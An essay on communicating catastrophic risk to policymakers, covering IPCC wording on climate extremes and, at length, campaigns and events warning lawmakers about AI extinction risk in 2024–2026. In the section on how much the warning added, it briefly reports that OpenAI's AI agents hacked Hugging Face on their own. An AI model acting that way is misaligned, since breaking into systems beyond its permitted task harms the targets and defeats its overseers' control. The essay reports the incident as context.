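The scientists disagreed about how soon the ice might go, and because they wanted to reach agreement, they left out what they disagreed about. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, an article based on the book *Discerning Experts*, explains how this can happen. Suppose most scientists think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. All of them accept that it could be between 1 and 10, so the group reports that range. This can leave out a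 lot of information. If eight out of ten equally credible experts expect 5 and the other two expect 100, the average is 24, which is more than twice the top of the reported range. A group that reports only what everyone accepts will tend to omit the extreme values, because those are usually what experts disagree about.

Nearly everyone accepted that West Antarctica posed a danger. Some thought it was remote, others thought it might be closer, and some refused to give an estimate because they thought the data were too poor. According to the article, they could all agree on the long run, so they reported a danger that was not imminent. Brysse and colleagues describe the result slightly differently, as a statement that there was "no consensus" on Antarctica's long-term future. In both accounts, the report gave no figure for rapid ice loss this century. O'Reilly and colleagues add that the outcome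 depended on who was in the writing groups and how they worked together.

Later reports handled the problem better. Baylor Fox-Kemper led the work on the sea-level chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment and helped to review the wording of its reports from 1990 to 2021. In Brown University's interview *How can climate scientists better communicate risk?*, he says that earlier reports did not capture "deep uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about possibilities whose likelihood scientists can't quantify, but that communication has improved in recent years. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 for very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. Experts can agree on that wording even if they would never agree on the probability of such a rise.

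### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"

An assessment can include a bad outcome but describe it in words that make readers dismiss it. The IPCC uses fixed terms for ranges of probability, such as "unlikely" for anything below 33%. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments that tested such terms with 4,150 people in Britain.

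The first experiment compared two phrases that the IPCC recommends, "unlikely" and "the likelihood is low", with two alternatives. Its 301 participants estimated what probability each phrase meant. They also completed a sentence about a flood with a reason why it might happen (the area is close to the river) or might not (it is far from the river). They then imagined a scientist using the phrase in a discussion and judged whether that scientist agreed with the others. Finally, they looked at a graph of projections and chose a sea level rise that the phrase would suit.

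| Phrase | Average probability | Gave a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with others | Chose a rise outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

People understood all four phrases to mean about the same probability, but "unlikely" made them think of reasons the event would not happen. It also suggested to many that scientists disagreed and that the outcome was too extreme for any model to produce. In a second experiment, people who had understood the graph perfectly chose impossible values just as often as those who had not, so misreading the graph did not explain those choices.

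In another experiment, 802 people estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with an IPCC statement about warming of 3°C. The average estimate was 42 when this warming was described as "unlikely", 59 when it was given "a small probability", and 62 when it was given a "10–33% probability". The average was 40 when the statement was that warming would "likely" stay below 3°C. Juanchich and colleagues therefore recommend phrases such as "a small probability", and a numerical probability works about as well.

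Peter Sandman believes that people round very small probabilities down to zero, and these results suggest that the word "unlikely" encourages something similar even for a chance of nearly one in five. An adviser can avoid the word without changing the stated risk. It is less clear that better wording makes people more concerned. Concern was the same for every version in the experiment with 802 people, but "a small probability" caused more concern in a later one with 873. The effect on perceived agreement also shrank or vanished when the projected change was larger than people already expected. The very worst cases involve such changes, so the new wording may help least with them.

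A phrase that makes people see more agreement among scientists is an improvement only if the scientists agree. Experts on West Antarctica disagreed in 2007, so an official who inferred disagreement from the word "unlikely" would have been correct. Juanchich and colleagues tested the public and say that researchers still need to find out whether policymakers react the same way.

### The dispute over the worst climate scenarios

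The harshest critics of the IPCC's caution think it has become dangerous. PreventionWeb's *What lies beneath* summarises a 2018 report that accepts that political pressure once made the IPCC's reticence understandable, but calls it "dangerously misleading" now that climate impacts are accelerating. The report describes climate change as an existential risk unless emissions fall fast, and calls for climate research and negotiations to treat it as one.

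Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue more modestly, in *Climate Endgame*, that researchers know too little about the worst cases to say how likely a catastrophe is. Studies that counted words in IPCC reports found that warming of 3°C or more gets less coverage than its probability warrants. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to scientists' tendency to err on the side of caution ("least drama"), the IPCC's consensus process, the difficulty of studying complicated disasters, and the Paris Agreement, which led researchers to concentrate on its targets of 1.5°C and 2°C.

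Kemp and colleagues' best evidence is that warming could be severe even if governments know how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere will contain. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the concentration would eventually warm the Earth by 3°C, but according to Kemp and colleagues, there is an 18% chance that the figure is above 4.5°C.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reply that researchers already give catastrophe plenty of attention. About half of all mentions of scenarios in the IPCC's recent volumes on impacts refer to the most extreme emissions scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible. Under a high-end scenario that Burgess et al. consider more plausible, the IPCC expects warming of 2.1–3.5°C by 2100, and the economic damage estimates they cite range from about 2% to 15% of world output. They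 also warn that frightening forecasts can lead to bad policy. Predictions of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries.

In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp and colleagues answer that high emissions, high warming and catastrophe are different things. Moderate emissions could cause high warming if the Earth responds strongly, and moderate warming could cause a catastrophe in a fragile society. The IPCC range that Burgess and colleagues cite, 2.1–3.5°C, supports the first point because it leaves about a one in twenty chance of more than 3.5°C. The second point is harder to quantify. Kemp and colleagues list five stages where things could go wrong, from emissions to how people respond. If each independently had a 1% chance of producing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. But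 the 1% is only an illustration, and it is hard to see how a bad result at the first stage, such as high emissions, would be a catastrophe on its own.

Both sides may be right about the literature. A study exaggerates the risk if it assumes an implausible amount of coal use and presents the result as the normal future, while one that assumes plausible emissions but reports only the central estimate leaves out unlikely but severe outcomes. Researchers can make both mistakes at once, and officials would then hear too much about a world that will probably never exist and too little about what could go wrong in the likely one.

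An essay in Asterisk accuses campaigners and some scientists of suppressing uncertainty for political effect. It argues that uncertainty was once the main reason to cut emissions, just as people buy insurance against a fire that may never come, but that activists began to treat talk of uncertainty as denial. According to the essay, they preferred to present climate change as a certain and current disaster, which they could blame on fossil fuel companies in court. The essay also criticises scientists for calling the highest emissions scenario "business as usual" when that scenario assumes coal use per person will grow sixfold by 2100.

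One of the essay's main targets is the historian Naomi Oreskes, who also co-wrote the paper on least drama. The two accusations are compatible, because the essay is mostly about campaigners, lawsuits and the press, while the paper is about formal assessments. The essay even relies on the IPCC's caution, citing its finding of no clear worldwide increase in hurricanes, droughts, floods or wildfires to show that activists exaggerate.

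### What a planner does with a high figure

The worst cases matter to governments when they decide how high to build sea walls. Fox-Kemper gives the example of scientists who predict that the sea will rise by one metre, or possibly as much as two. A town that builds a wall for 1.25 metres will be flooded if the sea rises by two. But if scientists stress the higher figure and the sea never reaches it, the town will have wasted money, perhaps moved people from their homes for nothing, and lost trust in scientists.

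In this example with invented costs, a town can build a low sea wall for £100 million, which protects it against a one-metre rise in sea level, or a high wall for £250 million, which protects it against two metres. If the sea rises two metres and the town has only the low wall, floods do £2 billion of damage. The town could also build a low wall on wide foundations for £120 million and spend another £160 million raising it if the sea rises quickly.

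| Plan | Expected cost if two metres has a 5% chance | Expected cost if it has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | £200 million | £300 million |
| High wall | £250 million | £250 million |
| Low wall on wide foundations | £128 million | £136 million |

A planner choosing between the low wall and the high one needs to know whether the chance of two metres is above 7.5%, and experts on ice sheets can't provide that kind of number. The wide foundations are better than the plain low wall at any chance above about 1%, so the planner can choose them without a precise probability, but does need to have heard that two metres is possible. An official who knew only the range of 18 to 59 centimetres would have had no reason to pay for them.

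London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan schedules defences for the expected rise in sea level and keeps larger ones in reserve in case the sea rises faster. This works only if engineers notice the change early enough to build the larger defences. It also suits a wall better than a power station, because engineers can't raise a power station later. For buildings like that, planners have to decide at the start how much protection against unlikely, extreme rises to pay for.

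The high figure therefore doesn't always lead to a much larger budget. In this example, it adds £20 million to the initial cost. If advisers leave out the worst case because they expect the treasury to refuse the high wall, the cheap foundations may not get built either.

### Climate policy under cautious reports

Governments have adopted many climate policies since the first IPCC report, including the Paris Agreement and large subsidies for clean energy. Global emissions also kept rising, and Kemp and colleagues expected warming of about 2.4°C by 2100 even if governments met all their promises for 2030. If the reports were cautious throughout, a defender of caution could cite the policies as evidence that it works, while a critic could cite the emissions and expected warming to argue that a blunter IPCC would have achieved more.

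Neither argument works, because nobody can observe how governments would have responded to more alarming reports. Comparing countries doesn't help much, since every government received the same assessments and the wording therefore cannot explain why some did more than others. Comparing periods doesn't help much either, because the science, the price of renewable energy and the governments in power all changed between reports.

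Officials also heard stronger warnings than those in the IPCC's cautious summaries. A conference in Toronto warned in 1988 that the consequences of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war", and the UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called it an "existential threat". Any effect of the IPCC's restraint is therefore hard to separate from the effect of these warnings. Governments also influence the summaries, because they approve them, and those that don't want to act may ask for cautious wording. Weak policy would then accompany cautious reports even if the wording had no effect on policy.

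Diplomats put the 1.5°C target in the Paris Agreement and asked the IPCC for a report on it, which appeared in 2018. A newspaper then ran a headline saying the world had 12 years to limit a "climate change catastrophe". An essay in Asterisk calls this an obvious misrepresentation, but concedes that the activism it inspired "arguably, worked", and links that activism to the climate spending of President Joe Biden's administration. The concession carries some weight because the writer dislikes this kind of alarm. The essay also argues that the short deadline steered the money towards already mature technologies, such as solar panels and wind turbines, so alarm may have affected what the government funded as well as how much it spent.

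Legislators may also miss the message, however carefully scientists word it. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* found that both groups underestimate how urgently emissions need to peak. It also noted that little is known about whether members of parliament understand the main points of the IPCC's summaries.

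## What happened when lawmakers were told AI could cause extinction

Researchers have run hardly any experiments on how politicians react to alarming messages, but the non-profit campaign group ControlAI has warned several hundred politicians about human extinction and counted how many then backed its campaign. ControlAI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, because it thinks such a system could wipe out humanity. Its staff began asking British parliamentarians for meetings in December 2024. A similar warning reached the US Congress more abruptly in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and millions of people read his reasons.

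### The briefings in Britain

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, an adviser, describes the first months of ControlAI's work. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed over 70 parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Some 80–85% knew AI mainly from occasionally using programs such as ChatGPT, and they rarely had staff with time to study it.

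The advisers opened by showing the parliamentarian a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Then they handed over the list of names. They avoided opening with their own claim that "AI poses an extinction risk" because a listener would ask how, and a stranger from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Next, they explained that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and that bridges, medicines and aircraft have to pass safety tests before use. They also brought press cuttings and a poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. Finally, they asked the parliamentarian to support the campaign publicly.

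Most of the objections García Martínez reports were not about the size of the disaster. Some parliamentarians suspected the companies of exaggerating AI's power to attract investors. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. Others felt that action was futile because governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. The advisers had an answer to each objection. For example, they told those who suspected hype that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google to speak about the danger.

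One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met agreed to support its campaign. People had told the group at the start that no lawmaker would sign such a strong statement. García Martínez treats signatures as better evidence than compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time.

### What 125 signatures show

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. When ControlAI started, only one serving legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. About three staff did the British work, and they began with no contacts in Parliament.

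These signatures are good evidence against the idea that politicians stop listening when someone mentions extinction. An official told Nathan and Hyams that talk of global catastrophic risk sounds "too far out" to senior leaders, but dozens of lawmakers signed after hearing about extinction, which is worse.

Lawmakers who signed the statement committed to less than the campaign's description suggests. lgonza describes it as recognising the risk of extinction, but the text says only that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called that risk a priority. The signatories themselves claim that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A lawmaker can sign while privately doubting that AI will kill anybody. Signing doesn't oblige anyone to vote for a bill, and ministers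 had already accepted the request in principle. The advisers described the full danger in the meeting, then asked for support on the more familiar ground of national security.

lgonza gives a conversion rate of about 48.5%. The rate covers politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it, and leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. If the 160 or so meetings were each with a different, undecided lawmaker, about 80 signed after a briefing. The other 45 or so would then have signed without one, so some of the lawmakers who signed after a briefing might have done so anyway.

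The 48.5% rate also leaves out lawmakers who ignored the invitation. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says its staff initially contacted all British lawmakers. By lgonza's count, about 8.9% of them signed. Those who accepted a meeting were probably more curious or worried about AI than those who did not reply. The 48.5% figure may be more relevant for an adviser who already has a meeting with a minister, but a campaign deciding whether to write to a whole parliament should expect something closer to 9%.

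There is also no comparison group, because ControlAI never briefed some lawmakers on fraud or job losses instead and asked them to sign the same request. A milder briefing might have won fewer signatures or more. The polls, famous names, press cuttings and earlier signatures of colleagues could also have helped. The share of lawmakers who signed rose from one in three in May 2025 to almost one in two a year later. This suggests that something other than the word "extinction" mattered, because the advisers had used it from the beginning.

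lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns instead, and concludes that it recruited at or near the fastest rate. This depends on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. The table counts only MPs, using the evaluation's own figures.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (binding regulation of AI) | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
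| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Big Ask (a climate change law) | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

ControlAI still did well for a small group with an unfamiliar subject. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, and polls already showed that 61% of the public favoured a referendum. But the Big Ask also achieved an act of Parliament, which ControlAI has not yet done.

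Members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the evaluation and recommend giving ControlAI more money. They disclose this conflict of interest, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. Nobody independent appears to have checked the conversion rate.

### From signatures to an amendment

After the briefings, the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. On 18 March 2026, MPs from several parties tabled an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with the group's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale harm to human life. It would also require the minister to report on possible causes, including superintelligence.

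The amendment is a good example of proposing a small, specific task after describing the whole danger. A power to switch off a data centre would help in a serious cyberattack as well as against an AI that had escaped control. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

ControlAI mostly reached backbenchers and peers, who can speak and propose amendments but do not run departments. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI, although ControlAI staff did brief the prime minister's office. The briefings are therefore weak evidence of how a minister with a budget would react. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees held hearings on superintelligence.

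### Jobs and children against extinction

Messages about extinction do much worse in tests on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

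Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children were close behind and more consistent. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most population groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, though they say they did not test these explanations.

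This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if every message would move people to act. Each theme has only three messages, so one badly worded message can greatly lower its theme's ranking. A line about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt reality did this to the mental health theme. People who pick a message in a survey also may not act on it. In focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and seldom connected the problem with politics.

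The result doesn't contradict ControlAI's, because a stranger reads only one sentence about extinction, while a parliamentarian has 45 minutes to see a list of signatories and ask questions. A campaign could sensibly talk to voters about jobs and to lawmakers about extinction, as long as it told neither group anything false.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over present harms will lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which would also help prevent catastrophes. They warn that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. Arguing from present benefits usually carries this risk, because a government can solve the smaller problem and leave the larger one untouched. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand action on AI. They take extinction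 seriously, so they have no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail, but some of them have a professional interest in campaigns like those they recommend.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and leads an institute that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The organisers surveyed the audience of about 180 before and after the event, and 89 people answered both times.

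They estimated the probability of extinction or something similarly severe by choosing from ranges, assuming companies continue largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by about six percentage points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median moved from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

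The message did not put the audience off, but they had chosen to attend a talk about a book whose title refers to everyone dying. Before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no control group, and attendees may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. Soares is also an author of the study, which measures his own persuasiveness. The most useful result is probably that people new to the subject changed their views most, since nearly all the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed were also new to it.

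### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics expect extinction warnings, even persuasive ones, to make lawmakers neglect biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this concern on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Participants read five headlines about either existential risk, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

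The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. In the second of three experiments, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the result was probably due to chance.

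Hoes does not seem to have been seeking a result that favored people who worry about extinction. When she announced the paper, she called their concern "sci-fi doom", wording that *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* criticizes.

Parliaments are less able than individuals to attend to several concerns at once, because a committee that spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Experiments on how people respond to headlines can't rule out this effect in parliaments.

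### One week in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI under human control, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%. Coxon's post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

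Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session. Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would make developers build in a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Voters were asking questions too. Two parents approached Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's hockey match to ask what was going on, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

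House Republican leaders, who controlled the timetable, were less impressed. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and they planned to use some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. On Thursday President Donald Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction and was worried about losing to China, according to The Indian Express.

At least one lawmaker reacted as those who favour scaling down would predict. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. But the lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save staff the trouble of learning the subject. The warning apparently failed to persuade this person, but did not stop them from backing a modest step that would help with the danger.

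A bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety seemed close on 10 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on another bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By 29 September, talks on a joint bill had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That same day, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that relies on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits.

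### The suspicion of a sales pitch

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation would surely be able to do routine work such as answering emails. He compares Coxon's post with an open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development. Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry after that letter.

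The order of events doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted investment, and the faster development then made people more worried. The advertisements Serazio studied present AI as efficient and empowering. A company that wanted to reassure buyers before a share sale would also have good reason not to mention that AI could cause extinction.

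Allies of the Trump administration and the industry suspected a different motive, suggesting that non-profit groups had worked with Coxon on his departure to win stricter regulation. Coxon said he had consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. This suspicion is hard to reconcile with the other one, that the warning was meant to enrich the industry, but both gave lawmakers an excuse to discount what he said.

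This is the problem in Colo's model, where nobody believes experts because they have a motive to exaggerate. The experts in that model give up nothing by sending their message. Coxon gave up shares in a company that might soon be worth trillions, so his message was more credible than the same words from a chief executive who kept his shares. When parliamentarians mention hype, ControlAI's advisers make a similar argument by pointing to employees who were willing to forfeit millions of dollars to speak.

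### The steps reached by December

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members from both parties. The caucus plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. But in early December there was still no clear agreement on what a law should contain (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

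The table places each result on the steps from attention to law and lists other things that could have caused it.

| Result | Highest step reached | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's work in Britain | Public statements, and an amendment that MPs have proposed | Polls, press coverage, signatures of colleagues |
| ControlAI's work in Canada | Attention (hearings) | Other groups' campaigns, news about AI |
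| Calls for action in Congress | Public statements | AI hacking incidents that summer |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises by companies | The incidents, and the companies' own calls for oversight |
| House caucus | Attention | The incidents, the election result |
| Federal bills on kill switches, audits and superintelligence | Proposed laws | Work that began before September |

None of these results is an enacted law. The California and New York laws on catastrophic risk from AI came before Coxon's warning. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, too soon for the post to have been the cause.

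### How much the warning added

By September, lawmakers had many other reasons to worry about AI. That summer the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face on their own. People were also angry about data centres, surveillance cameras and possible job losses. In July John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had said he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" from AI, and six House members had proposed compulsory security audits. The incidents and earlier lobbying were therefore enough to start legislation without Coxon.

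Earlier warnings also suggest that his words alone were not enough. The heads of leading AI companies had signed the statement about extinction in 2023, and Senate Democrats had formed a working group on AI that year. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Senator John Hickenlooper admits to "a perception that we haven't done anything" since then. Soares had made the same argument for years and said that it "never broke containment until now". ControlAI had been briefing Congress since mid-2025, and says on its page about its US work that it has reached over 100 members and staff. This time, Congress had also seen AI systems break into a real company.

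The warning drew attention to the risk. Luna's request for a special session and the questions from Gottheimer's constituents came within days of the post, and Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI got more than ten times its usual number of readers. The effect on legislation is much less clear. The incidents seem to have made the danger believable and Coxon seems to have made it urgent, but nobody can know how lawmakers would have responded in September to the hacking without the resignation.

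The elections don't settle the matter either. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those who feared extinction. Voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many of them turned out because of local problems, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. In November, a scandal about the head of the chip maker Nvidia gave Congress another reason to act, this time on exports to China.

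### Ten per cent is not a small probability

The people who gave these warnings think the danger is both enormous and fairly likely. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. The median AI researcher was less worried, giving 5% in a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite.

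Hubinger gave lawmakers a figure of one in ten, which few people would round down to zero, though Peter Sandman thinks they do that with very unlikely disasters. Axios compares the warning to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

ControlAI's briefings avoid the difficulty in another way, since none of the talking points that García Martínez lists includes a probability of extinction. Parliamentarians were free to imagine their own, and those who saw the names of Nobel laureates and company heads probably imagined a fairly high one. The British and American evidence therefore shows that an adviser can tell lawmakers how bad a disaster would be and still get a hearing, but not that the reception would be the same if the adviser had to add that the yearly chance is one in 10,000.
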